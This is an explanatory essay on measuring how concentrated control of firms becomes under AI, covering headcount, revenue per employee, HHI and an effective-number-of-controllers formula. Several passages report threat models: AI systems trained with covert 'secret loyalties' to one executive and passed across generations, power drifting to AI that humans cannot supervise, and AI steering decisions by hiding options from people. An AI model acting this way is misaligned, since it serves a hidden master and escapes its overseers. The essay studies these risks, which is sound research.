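# Headcount, revenue per employee and other indicators of how few people control an AI-driven economy

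## Why might AI leave fewer people in control of firms?

Control of a firm is the ability to decide what the firm does, or to stop it from doing something. In a company with thousands of employees, many people have had a little control, because even the most powerful owner needed staff to get anything done. AI systems now do part of the work that staff did, and some researchers expect them to do nearly all of it. The number of people who control a given share of output could then fall, which is called control concentration.

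Few official statistics directly count the people who control firms. Economists can use headcount (the number of people on a firm's own payroll), revenue per employee (yearly revenue divided by headcount), measures of market concentration, records of who owns and votes shares, organization charts, and labor's share of income. Statisticians designed most of these to measure something else, and each can change a lot without any change in who is in control.

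Control of a firm is different from wealth, productivity and market power. Wealth is the easiest of these to confuse with control, but a retired couple can own many non-voting shares in a company and have no say in it, and a hired chief executive can run the same company while owning almost none of it. Productivity is output per worker or per hour, and a factory can double it by buying better machines while keeping the same board and managers. Market power is the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers to a rival. A city-owned water monopoly has a lot of market power but answers to a council and, through it, to voters. One family may own a hundred competing restaurants that have hardly any market power.

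### Deciding and being needed

Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 economics prize with Bengt Holmström, started from the fact that no contract covers every eventuality. When the parties disagree about something the contract doesn't cover, someone must have the right to decide, so the contract must specify who, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a summary of the work for lay readers. That right is separate from pay, and in Hart's theory it can supply an incentive where nobody can write a workable bonus into the contract. Decision rights can also move without anyone selling a share. Under typical venture capital contracts, founders make most decisions while the firm does well, and investors gain rights when results deteriorate.

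By Hart's test, the people who decide in a company are its owners, its directors and the executives to whom they delegate. A warehouse worker has no right to decide, but can resist those who do. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber and define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favors, "including over the resistance of others". Employees can resist because the work stops without them. They can strike, quit, work slowly, refuse an order or call a journalist. A chief executive whose engineers think a product is dangerous has to persuade them, replace them or give up.

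Employees whom a firm needs can block a plan by refusing to carry it out, but they seldom get to choose what happens instead. This veto is hard to observe because most employees carry out most instructions without a second thought. Its main effect is to dissuade executives from giving orders that staff would refuse, so a count of strikes would miss nearly all of it.

The payroll also doesn't show whom a firm needs. Davis (2026) points out in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* that DoorDash, the American delivery company, has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, or about 340 drivers per employee. Deliveries would stop if the drivers stopped working, yet headcount leaves them all out. But a single driver can refuse a job without anyone at DoorDash noticing. How much control people get from being needed depends on how easily the firm can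 replace them and whether they can act together.

### From replacing staff to deciding alone

The argument that AI concentrates control starts with how much companies pay their workers. Fortune (2026) reported the writer Daniel Miessler's estimate that the world's knowledge workers receive roughly $50 trillion a year, along with his view that companies never wanted to pay it. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 article by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought for the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the pay of all human labor at about $50 trillion. Knowledge workers earn more than manual workers but make up only 20 to 30 percent of the workforce. Even if their total pay is lower than Miessler estimated, companies still have an incentive to replace them.

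AI could leave fewer people in control of firms by reducing leaders' need for workers' consent. Hadshar argues that anyone in charge of a large undertaking has to convince the workforce that it is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. In an 80,000 Hours interview, she describes the need to convince workers as a limit on "how crazy your project can be", and she expects AI workforces to remove it. This limit was sometimes weak already, because an employer can need workers who have no real chance to refuse. Most Manhattan Project workers, for example, did not know what they were building.

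A firm's need for its employees' consent may not fall in step with its headcount. A firm that could replace its staff next month already depends on them somewhat less, even if it keeps them all. But a firm that has cut its staff from 1,000 to 20 may depend on those 20 more than it ever depended on anyone, if AI cannot do their jobs. Hadshar says in the 80,000 Hours interview that human labor, especially manual work, could become much more valuable before it becomes less so. Economic models of automation can produce the same pattern, with wages rising at first and then collapsing before the last tasks are automated. The remaining employees would then gain leverage for a while and lose it quickly.

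The people just below the top are also at risk. A chief executive has needed senior managers to pass on orders and a board to back those orders. If loyal AI systems took over that work, a leader could carry out decisions directly, without a coalition, which Stead and Hobbs call "unitary leadership". This argument is weakest for directors, because a board's right to dismiss the chief executive comes from law and the company's charter, and it holds however many jobs AI takes. But directors could lose the ability to use that right well if every report they read comes from systems that the chief executive directs.

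This reasoning also assumes that AI systems do what the people directing them want, and that those people can keep using them. A company that runs on a rented model stops operating if the supplier cuts it off. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. So part of the veto that employees held may pass to a few suppliers, and that concentration would not show up in any single firm's headcount.

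### Seizure or drift

Hadshar describes three ways a small group of people could come to make all the important decisions. People could use AI to seize existing institutions. Some could grow rich enough to bypass those institutions. Or the public could lose its ability to understand what is happening and organize against it. In this account, control could concentrate both among firms and within them, as those with the best AI outgrow the rest and a few people at the top of each come to direct a workforce of machines.

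In the most deliberate version, the head of an AI company has its systems trained to serve that one person covertly, giving the systems what researchers call secret loyalties. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and governments buy the systems. Human staff might have noticed the scheme or told others about it. Hadshar also sketches a quieter case, in which a fictional company, Apex AI, holds three of the nine seats on a government council. It gets its way without a majority because its systems draft the proposals and produce the forecasts that the other members rely on. Counting seats would therefore overstate how many people are in control.

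Hadshar's reasoning depends on unequal access to AI. Money has always bought labor, but slowly, because recruits have particular skills, some refuse the work, and past a certain size an organization gains little from adding more people. Copies of an AI system need only computing power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar says there might be no concentration to worry about if everyone gained equally from this, but she expects the rich to get much more AI labor and better systems.

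*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion without assuming a schemer. It argues that people keep the economy roughly in line with human wishes both explicitly, for instance by boycotting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because production relies on human labor and thought. (This is not exactly the distinction between deciding and being needed, because a strike is an explicit act that works only if the strikers are needed.) The paper argues that the implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

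Competition can leave fewer people in control of firms even if no one wants that outcome. A firm that insists on strict human oversight is slower than rivals that delegate to AI, so its managers hand over a little more authority each year. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to human workers but have few equivalents for AI systems, which gives firms another reason to use AI. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people to do it, which makes automation more likely.

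The two accounts differ somewhat on intent. Hadshar includes both deliberate seizure and impersonal economic forces among her routes, and in the 80,000 Hours interview she gives the economic forces more weight than her colleague Tom Davidson does. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that doesn't require anyone to seize power deliberately. The larger disagreement is over who ends up with the power. Hadshar defines her subject so that some humans always hold it, while Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to AI systems, because the work would be too fast and too complex for anyone to supervise. A company could then have a full board whose members approve recommendations they cannot judge. To catch such cases, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised.

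In the data, a seizure of control would probably show up at one company, through changes such as rewritten voting rights, departing directors, or new limits on who may use the best models. Competitive pressure should appear across an industry at about the same time, including in firms whose managers would have preferred to go slower. Both arguments are forecasts about more capable AI, and neither rests on a measured loss of control. Hadshar says in the 80,000 Hours interview that if systems stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

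### The case that AI spreads control

The same technology could put more people in charge of firms. Starting a company takes capital, labor, supplies, distribution and a legal entity, and Davis, a professor of management and sociology at the University of Michigan, argues that founders can increasingly rent all of these instead of buying or hiring them. This alarms Davis, who worries about corporations that no human runs. But cheap entry also lets a laid-off accountant or programmer open a competing business and leave the billing, the marketing and much of the product to AI. Someone who used to have a small share of a veto over an employer's decisions now decides what a firm does. That person has gained control by any definition, but whether such firms are multiplying is a separate, empirical question.

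Incumbents may also be less safe than they look. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that entrepreneurs displaced the English landed aristocracy during the industrial revolution, even though the aristocracy owned capital and started from a strong position. This is good evidence that control can change hands when technology moves fast, but much weaker evidence that control spreads, since a new elite can be as small as the old one. Hadshar suggests that if progress comes to depend less on enormous training runs and more on the computing power used while a model answers, more companies could afford to compete at the frontier, and competition could keep good models available to everyone.

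Lower startup costs will probably increase the number of people who run a business. It is far less clear that they will increase the number who control a given share of output, because a million sole owners can together produce less than one giant company. An owner who rents everything also decides only within the terms that suppliers set, and the supply of AI can be highly concentrated. NVIDIA accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs.

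### The starting point

By one crude measure, economic power is still widely spread among companies. Hadshar observes that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output. Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes in about $680 billion, or roughly 0.6 percent of the $110 trillion world GDP. Even this considerably overstates its share, because Walmart's revenue includes the cost of the goods it resells. GDP counts only value added, which is revenue minus what a firm pays other firms for goods and services. The measure also does not show whether one shareholder controls several firms.

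The number of people on payrolls can change very differently from the number in control. Suppose 1,000 firms each have 1,000 employees, ten of whom make the decisions, so that 10,000 of the million employees are decision-makers. If AI lets every firm shrink to 50 employees, headcount falls by 95 percent and the same 10,000 people still decide, though the 950,000 who left have lost whatever veto they had. If all million employees leave to run one-person businesses, the firms have no one on their payrolls, but a hundred times as many people make decisions. If a single investor buys control of all 1,000 firms and fires nobody, headcount stays at a million, but one person can overrule everyone. Payroll figures would reflect the layoffs and the departures but not the takeover. Any statistic on the subject therefore has to distinguish a fall in the number of people in control from a fall in the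 number on payrolls.

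## How can the number of people in control be measured?

A measure of control has to start from the people who control firms and how much output each person controls. Competition authorities address a similar problem when they measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, which produce an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400, or 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. U.S. authorities generally consider markets above 1,800 highly concentrated.

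The reciprocal of an HHI is easier to interpret than the HHI itself. If shares are written as fractions instead of percentages, the HHI runs from 0 to 1, and the four firms' 2,600 becomes 0.26. One divided by 0.26 is about 3.8, so their market is as concentrated as one with 3.8 firms of equal size. The American threshold of 1,800 likewise corresponds to between five and six equal firms. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) credits this interpretation to a 1969 paper by Adelman.

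### From firms to people

Nothing in the arithmetic requires the shares to belong to firms. The effective number of controllers applies it to people:

N = 1/Σs²

Here s is the share of output that one person ultimately controls, and the sum runs over everyone who controls any. The person at the top of a chain of control counts as the one in control, so if a woman controls a holding company that controls a factory, the factory's output counts as hers. Output means value added, since revenue counts resold goods more than once.

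In an economy of a hundred one-person firms, each producing one unit, every owner controls 1 percent of output. The squared shares add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so N, which is one divided by that sum, is 100. If the same hundred people instead work in one firm and still produce a hundred units, but a single owner controls all of the output, that owner's share is 1 and N falls to 1. Output per worker is one unit in both cases, so productivity figures would not show the change.

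Counting by firm can be just as misleading as looking at productivity. In an economy of ten equal firms, the squared shares add up to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which gives an N of 10. Suppose one person controls seven of those firms and three other people control one each. Counted by person, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.52, and N is about 1.9. Four people control firms, but control is slightly more concentrated than if two people each had half.

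Squaring the shares makes N depend mostly on the largest ones. If one person controls half of all output and a million sole owners split the rest, N is just under 4, and another million sole owners would hardly change it. A measure of control over output should work this way, but finding out how many people run a business of any size requires a plain count.

*Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2009) used the same reciprocal to define an effective number of shareholders for each listed company in 48 countries. Many British companies had more than 20 leading shareholders, while few Italian ones had more than five. But control of the whole stock market was most concentrated in the countries where individual companies looked most widely held. This can happen because ten companies with ten equal shareholders each may have a hundred different shareholders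 between them, or the same ten. An average over companies therefore cannot show how concentrated control is across the whole economy.

Nobody seems to have calculated N by person for a whole economy, probably because it is hard to find out who ultimately controls each firm. Britain has some of the most useful data. Its companies must report anyone who holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or who can appoint or remove most of the board. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy, 2021) uses this register to trace control of 4.2 million companies. However, companies file the entries themselves and give holdings only in wide bands, such as 25 to 50 percent, and someone with 24 percent may not appear. A researcher would also have to match the register to output figures.

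N is also hard to calculate for large listed companies because their biggest shareholders are often banks and fund managers. Individual people seldom appeared near the top of Glattfelder and Battiston's international ranking. Someone calculating N would have to decide whether a fund's votes belong to its chief executive, its voting committee or the savers whose money it invests, and this choice could change N enormously.

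### What the formula leaves out

N is easiest to calculate when each firm has one controller, but many firms have several. Dividing a firm's output among them in proportion to their votes can give a badly wrong N. Suppose three partners hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes in a firm that decides by simple majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the partner with 2 percent has as much power as each of the others. In a firm with two partners who hold 51 and 49 percent, the larger partner decides everything. Dividing output by votes gives an N of about 2 for both firms, but N should be 3 for the first and 1 for the second.

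The Shapley–Shubik index, a measure from game theory, gets both cases right. It considers every order in which the voters could join a coalition and records how often each voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each of the three partners gets a third of the power, and the partner with 51 percent gets all of it. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure control, warns that different indices of this kind can give the same person different scores. These indices also work poorly when companies own shares in each other.

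The formula leaves out employees' power to refuse. If the owner of the hundred-worker firm replaced every worker with AI systems, N would still be 1, even though the workers' veto, whose loss worries Hadshar, would be gone.

N also excludes regulators and lenders. A regulator can keep a drug off the market, and a bank can forbid a borrower to pay dividends until it has repaid a loan. Neither chooses what the firm makes, but a veto is also a form of control. Vetoes would be hard to include in N because the shares in the formula must add up to one, and ten people can each hold a complete veto over the same decision. N is therefore best read as the number of people who can make decisions, excluding those who can only block them.

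For AI, the most serious omission may be control through suppliers. A hundred sole owners who all rent the same AI model have an N of 100, even if its supplier could shut them all down. Akimitsu argues that control of an input nobody else can supply amounts to control of the output that requires it. Akimitsu estimates that use of the leading AI models has an HHI of about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, but a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Still, "control of the output" probably overstates a supplier's power. A supplier can threaten to cut off its customers, but it would lose their business if it did, and it cannot easily use such a blunt threat to direct what thousands of them do each day.

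### What makes a good indicator

Without a direct measure of the number of people in control (N), anyone tracking control has to use substitutes. A good substitute reflects control rather than something else, is hard to manipulate, is available early enough to act on, and has data going back many years.

Many popular indicators do not track how many people are in control. Revenue per employee rises when a firm buys better machines, regardless of who runs it. The online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that AI adoption figures have a similar flaw. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost power over their work or gained a very capable tool, and the adoption rate is the same either way. The essay suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI. That would help, though interviews are slow and hard to repeat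 every year across an economy.

Firms may game these indicators because they supply most of the numbers themselves. A company can quickly cut its headcount by moving staff to a contractor. An investor who wants to stay off the British register can hold 24 percent and rely on allies for the rest. In a merger case, lawyers can argue for a wider definition of the market, which lowers the HHI. The incentive to do this grows once a regulator starts to act on the figure.

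How quickly researchers can measure ownership depends partly on how they get the data. Glattfelder and Battiston's 2009 paper described ownership at the start of 2007. Polovnikov and colleagues downloaded the British register as it stood on August 2, 2021, and dated their paper about six weeks later. But even a register that companies updated every day could give a late warning, because a firm may stop depending on its staff years before anyone's voting rights change. By the time those rights change, the staff have little left to bargain with.

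An indicator needs a long history because firms have always merged, split up and laid people off, and without a baseline nobody can tell whether a recent change is unusual. It is hard to find an indicator that has a long history and also tracks control. Governments collected the series that go back many decades, such as employment and wages, for other purposes. The British register does track control, at least roughly, but the law that created it dates from 2015, so it cannot show how earlier waves of computing affected control.

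### The AI Power Disparity Index

One way to address the weakness of single indicators is to combine many of them. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, proposes an index of who has power over whom in AI. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's view of power as a relation between two parties. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how much power a company has without asking over whom.

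For each pair of actors, the index would describe one side's power over the other in six parts:

- bases, the resources it can draw on, such as data or money
- means, the ways it uses them, such as funding research or passing a law
- scope, the kinds of behavior it can affect in the other side
- degree, how much it changes the probability of each action
- the cost to it of exerting influence
- the cost to the other side of complying

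Kim and colleagues begin with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. There are twelve one-way relationships between these groups, so even this simple version would have 72 entries, many of which would need several indicators.

The paper sets no weights. Kim and colleagues would first convene experts from industry, universities, government and civil society using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's views and answer again until the responses stabilize. Anonymity is especially important here because some panelists will have power over others. The panel would choose the actors, indicators and data sources. The organizers would then set the weights, with further expert advice, by following a ten-step handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

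Kim and colleagues covered the first of the ten steps, the theory, but did not compute the index. Nobody seems to have published a computed version since.

Even a finished index would measure how much power the technology sector has over governments, universities and the public, whereas N measures how many people control the sector. If one investor bought control of every technology company, the sector would still have the same data, money and computing power, so its score might not change. The final version could split the sector into separate companies, but someone would still have to record who controls each one. Unlike N, the index could account for vetoes. For example, an entry for the cost of complying could record what it would cost a company to accept a supplier's demands.

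### The trouble with a single score

Kim and colleagues defend composite indices by pointing to the Human Development Index, which helped to widen economic policy beyond growth and income. A single number is easy to report and to compare over time. But someone has to decide how much each part counts, and the data seldom show which weights are right. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws against misinformation, scores governments by the powers they hold, with 1 point for the power to order a correction, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. The laws don't establish that prison is exactly five times as severe as a correction. The survey found the same overall regional pattern when it gave every power equal weight, but it still warns readers not to treat the index as a precise ranking.

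That check worked because the alternative weights happened to give a similar answer. For an index of control, different weights might give different answers, because its parts can move in opposite directions. If the index gave equal weight to falling headcount and to the concentration of voting rights, an economy where AI replaced half the workers while ownership spread could score the same as one where nobody lost a job and a single investor bought every company. An index can also count the same change twice if its parts overlap. Layoffs raise revenue per employee and tend to lower labor's share of income, so an index that included both measures would double-count layoffs.

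The simplest remedy is to publish the parts separately. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) did this in *The Agentic Economy* with figures on AI investment, AI adoption, robots, electricity and jobs, arguing that one index could hide the differences between them. Kim and colleagues would keep the scores but also publish a detailed profile of each actor and a written report. The HHI and N largely avoid the problem because they combine shares of a single quantity. Squaring the shares is also a choice about weights, but it doesn't require anyone to weigh unlike things, such as lost jobs and lost votes, against each other.

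### Other attempts

The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal name decision-making power as one of nine "grand challenges" in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, alongside topics such as growth and income distribution. Few measurements have been published, and most measure something related to human control of the economy rather than control itself. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) presents an AI Pluralism Index, with pilot results, that scores AI producers on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability, but a company could score well on all four and still be controlled by one person. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. The collection is useful, but it has the same weaknesses as the figures in it.

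Studies of share ownership come closest to measuring N. *The network of global corporate control* (2011), possibly the first numerical estimate of control, found that about 0.6 percent of shareholders held 80 percent of the control over multinational companies, weighted by revenue. The 0.6 percent figure is sensitive to the number of small investors. If a million savers each bought a few shares, the top holders would become a smaller fraction of all shareholders without gaining any control, and N would barely change.

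The most direct proposal comes from *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND. The paper finds no widely accepted metrics for the loss of human decision-making and proposes studying decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. It suggests tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and how many of their members are human. For example, on a nine-member board that decides by majority, at least five people must agree. If AI systems took over four of the seats, one person could win a vote with the support of those systems. If the chair gained the right to overrule everyone, the chair alone would be enough. This approach handles vetoes better than N does, because a person with a veto belongs to every coalition that can win.

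Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which one minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of a single dictator or a group of AI systems, so they look at who is in a coalition as well as its size. Their method is much harder to apply to an economy than to a board because it requires knowing how each firm actually makes decisions. AI can also influence a decision without holding a vote, by choosing which options people see. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this practically invisible because nobody knows about the options the AI left out.

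Boudreaux suggests that organizations could track how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Override rates would be fairly easy to collect, at least where software logs each recommendation and whether people followed it. But they are hard to interpret, because people may stop overriding a system either because it has become more accurate or because they have stopped checking its work. Auditors could distinguish the two by inserting a few recommendations they know are wrong and counting how many of them people accept.

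## What does revenue per employee measure?

Revenue per employee is one of the easiest indicators to calculate, since it takes only revenue from a company's income statement and headcount from its payroll. Some companies now advertise it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, put the figure in its earnings release in February 2026, and GTMnow's *The Revenue Per Employee Metric*, an issue of an investor's newsletter, calls it "the efficiency metric of the AI era". Often, a firm has a high figure because it has raised its prices or stopped employing some of the people it still depends on. The figure is then not evidence about control, because it doesn't show that the firm depends on few people.

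### Splitting the ratio

Revenue per employee is the product of two other ratios:

revenue / employees = (revenue / value added) × (value added / employees)

Value added, or revenue minus purchases from other firms, pays the staff, the lenders, the tax office and the owners, and replaces worn-out equipment.

The ratio of revenue to value added depends on how much a firm buys from other firms. A law firm that buys little besides office space and software might have a ratio of 1.2, while a supermarket, which buys almost everything it sells, might have a ratio of 5. Hiring an outside cleaning company or renting servers instead of doing the work in-house raises the ratio.

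Value added per employee depends on hours, skill, capital and prices. A shop that replaces two half-time cashiers with one full-time cashier has fewer employees but the same total hours of work. Skilled staff usually add more value each, but a firm can sometimes get more done by hiring more people at lower salaries. GTMnow gives the example of a company with $100 million of revenue and 200 employees, including 100 engineers who cost $25 million. If it spent the same money on 250 engineers in a cheaper country, its revenue per employee would fall from $500,000 to $286,000, although it could do far more engineering. A few dozen people can run a power station that cost a billion dollars, and its value added per employee is very high because it includes the return on that capital.

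Market power raises revenue per employee through higher prices, and it raises value added per employee by a larger percentage. Take a firm with 400 staff, $100 million of revenue and $20 million of purchases. Its revenue per employee is $250,000, and its value added per employee, which subtracts purchases, is $200,000. If the firm has so little competition that it can raise prices by 10 percent without losing a sale, its revenue per employee rises by 10 percent to $275,000. Its value added per employee rises by 12.5 percent to $225,000, because its purchases cost the same as before.

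### The same 400 people

Now suppose the firm keeps its old prices and moves 200 of its jobs to a contractor. The contractor hires the same 200 people and charges $20 million a year, all of which it spends on their pay.

| | Before | After | Firm and contractor together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Purchases | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
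| Value added | $80 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| Staff | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Revenue per employee | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Value added per employee | $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

The firm's revenue per employee doubles, though the same 400 people do the same work. Its ratio of revenue to value added rises by a third, from 1.25 to 1.67, and its value added per employee rises by half. Value added per employee rises because the contractor charges $100,000 per job, while the average job at the firm added $200,000 of value. If the contractor charged $200,000 per job, value added per employee would not change. Firms tend to outsource their lower-paid work, such as cleaning, security and customer support, so outsourcing usually makes the remaining staff look more productive.

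Control either spreads here or stays the same. One owner used to control all $80 million of value added, and now the contractor's owner controls $20 million of it. The effective number of controllers, N, rises from 1 to 1.6. If the contractor has no other customers, though, its owner may decide very little, and N should arguably stay at 1. The 200 workers can still stop the work, but they would have to strike against a different employer and may find it harder to act together with the people who stayed.

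### Workers on someone else's payroll

Apple designs its phones and pays other companies to assemble them, so its headcount leaves out the assembly workers. In its 2024 financial year it had about 164,000 employees, many of them in its shops, and revenue of $391 billion, or about $2.4 million per employee. Foxconn, its best-known assembler, employs several hundred thousand people, though some of them build products for other brands. Apple decides what the iPhone workers build and by when, and it depends on them. After thousands of workers fled Foxconn's locked-down plant in Zhengzhou in late 2022, Apple warned that it would ship fewer high-end iPhones than it had expected.

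AI companies rely in a similar way on data labelers, who write sample answers, rate a model's replies or tag images for it to learn from. Most labelers work through intermediaries, usually as contractors rather than employees. Surge AI, one of the largest intermediaries, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters, with at most a few hundred employees. The many thousands of labelers who did the work it sold count toward neither Surge's headcount nor that of the AI companies that bought the data.

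Leaving out contractors can also hide job losses, because a company can automate a whole outsourced department without changing its revenue per employee. Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Klarna had been buying that kind of work from outside firms, so replacing the agents lowered its costs without directly lowering its headcount.

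Rented computing affects the ratio in the same way as contractors. A company that buys AI chips instead of hiring analysts looks more efficient "by construction", according to GTMnow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost three times the $3.15 billion it spent on personnel (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Most of this computing does not replace Anthropic's own employees, because no number of engineers could answer customers' questions by hand. The replacement is more direct at a bank that uses Claude to do its analysts' work.

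Revenue per employee rises by the same amount whether a firm moves work to contractors or to machines. The difference matters a great deal for control, because a contractor's staff can refuse an order, while a data center has few people who could.

Renting computing also makes a firm dependent on its suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own the data centers that Anthropic uses, and Anthropic must pay them much of what it has promised no matter how little capacity it needs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A company can lay off staff much faster than it can get out of contracts like these. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November 2026.

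### What counts as revenue

Revenue causes as many problems in this ratio as headcount does. Vitol, the world's largest independent oil trader, had revenue of $279 billion in 2021 and $505 billion in 2022, though it delivered slightly less oil in the second year. That increase doesn't show that its staff became 81 percent more productive or that the firm needed fewer of them. Vitol's trading business has fewer than 2,000 employees, so its 2022 revenue was more than $250 million per employee. Nearly all of that money went to the companies that sold Vitol the oil. Its profit for 2022 was about $15 billion, or 3 percent of revenue.

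A milder version of this problem arises whenever a company sells through a partner. Under American accounting rules, a company that controls a product before the customer receives it is the principal and books the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges the sale is an agent and books its commission. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the full $100 and records the provider's cut as an expense. For some such sales, OpenAI books only its share, which the news site Semafor put at 20%.

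The same sale can therefore add five times as much to one company's revenue per employee as to the other's. A change in contract terms can also change the figure. The Information reported that under a revised deal, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a 20 percent share of sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so a $1 sale that used to bring OpenAI 20 cents of revenue may now bring it none.

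Across a whole company, the choice of method matters less than these examples suggest. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that booking only its own share would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of that revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. Together, these figures would imply that the partners keep about an eighth to a fifth of those sales. The effect may be larger for OpenAI. Semafor's source said that booking the full price would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was then much smaller than the $40 billion or more that Axios later reported.

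Annualizing recent sales can distort the ratio much more. Private AI companies often publish annual recurring revenue (ARR) or a "run rate", which scales up recent sales to a year. Anthropic and OpenAI both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, according to the news site The Decoder, and Anthropic adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions. In September 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was on course to exceed $65 billion, or more than $12 million for each of the 5,300 employees it had at the end of that month. But its actual revenue over the previous 12 months was about $6.6 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

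Both figures are accurate, and they differ because Anthropic was growing so fast. The higher one is a forecast based on sales holding up for a year. "Recurring" also overstates how secure this revenue is, because usage-based sales made up 80 percent of it in the first half of 2026 and many customers can leave at any time.

Even the lower figure depends on which headcount is used. It appears to be a year's revenue divided by the number of staff at the end of the year, when Anthropic was much larger than at the start. Dividing by average headcount would give a higher ratio.

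### Output or value capture

In *The AI Regime*, a working paper from the Institute of Economics at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, Moggi (2026) makes the more basic objection that revenue per employee at AI companies reflects who captures value rather than how much anyone produces. Steel output can be measured in tons, but a language model's answers have no standard unit, and their worth depends on what the customer does with them. Revenue therefore measures what customers will pay for access to models and computing that few companies own. High revenue per employee may be largely rent, in the economist's sense of income from owning something scarce.

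The paper describes three ways revenue can grow faster than staff. AI takes over some of a company's internal work, such as coding and documentation. A trained model can serve millions of users with little extra labor. Those users also generate data that improves the model, which makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Moggi illustrates the argument with rough figures for five technology companies but doesn't test it.

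Good evidence from other industries supports the claim that revenue is a poor guide to physical output. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied American plants that made simple products such as concrete, bread and ice, using data on both revenue and physical quantities. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so ranking plants by revenue understated the efficiency of those that charged the least, many of which were new. If revenue is misleading even for products this simple, it can easily be misleading for AI.

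GTMnow calculates that NVIDIA's revenue rose by 701 percent between 2022 and its latest financial year while its headcount rose by 60 percent, and attributes the jump in revenue per employee to a surge in demand. NVIDIA sold far more chips, and it could also charge high prices because buyers had few alternatives.

The stronger claim, that revenue per employee measures rent more than productivity, is much less convincing. Two of Moggi's three mechanisms, automating internal work and serving more users with the same staff, are ordinary productivity gains. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen steeply since 2023, which would be unexpected if pricing power explained most of the revenue growth.

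Revenue per employee is also a bad measure of value capture. Vitol's ratio is about a hundred times Apple's, yet Vitol keeps a tiny share of its revenue. Amazon is the largest cloud provider and has considerable market power, but its ratio is low because it employs so many warehouse workers, as Moggi acknowledges. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 to earn $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its revenue per employee was very high, but its suppliers, staff and users captured the value, and its investors paid the difference. Moggi is right that the ratio doesn't measure output. Profit or value added per employee would be a better indicator of rents.

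### Value added and supply-chain labor

Value added per employee removes some of these distortions completely. It excludes the cost of Vitol's oil because the oil is a purchase. The choice between gross and net revenue doesn't affect it either, because a company that books the full $100 must subtract its partner's cut. Value added can't be calculated from ARR, since it requires actual costs for an actual period.

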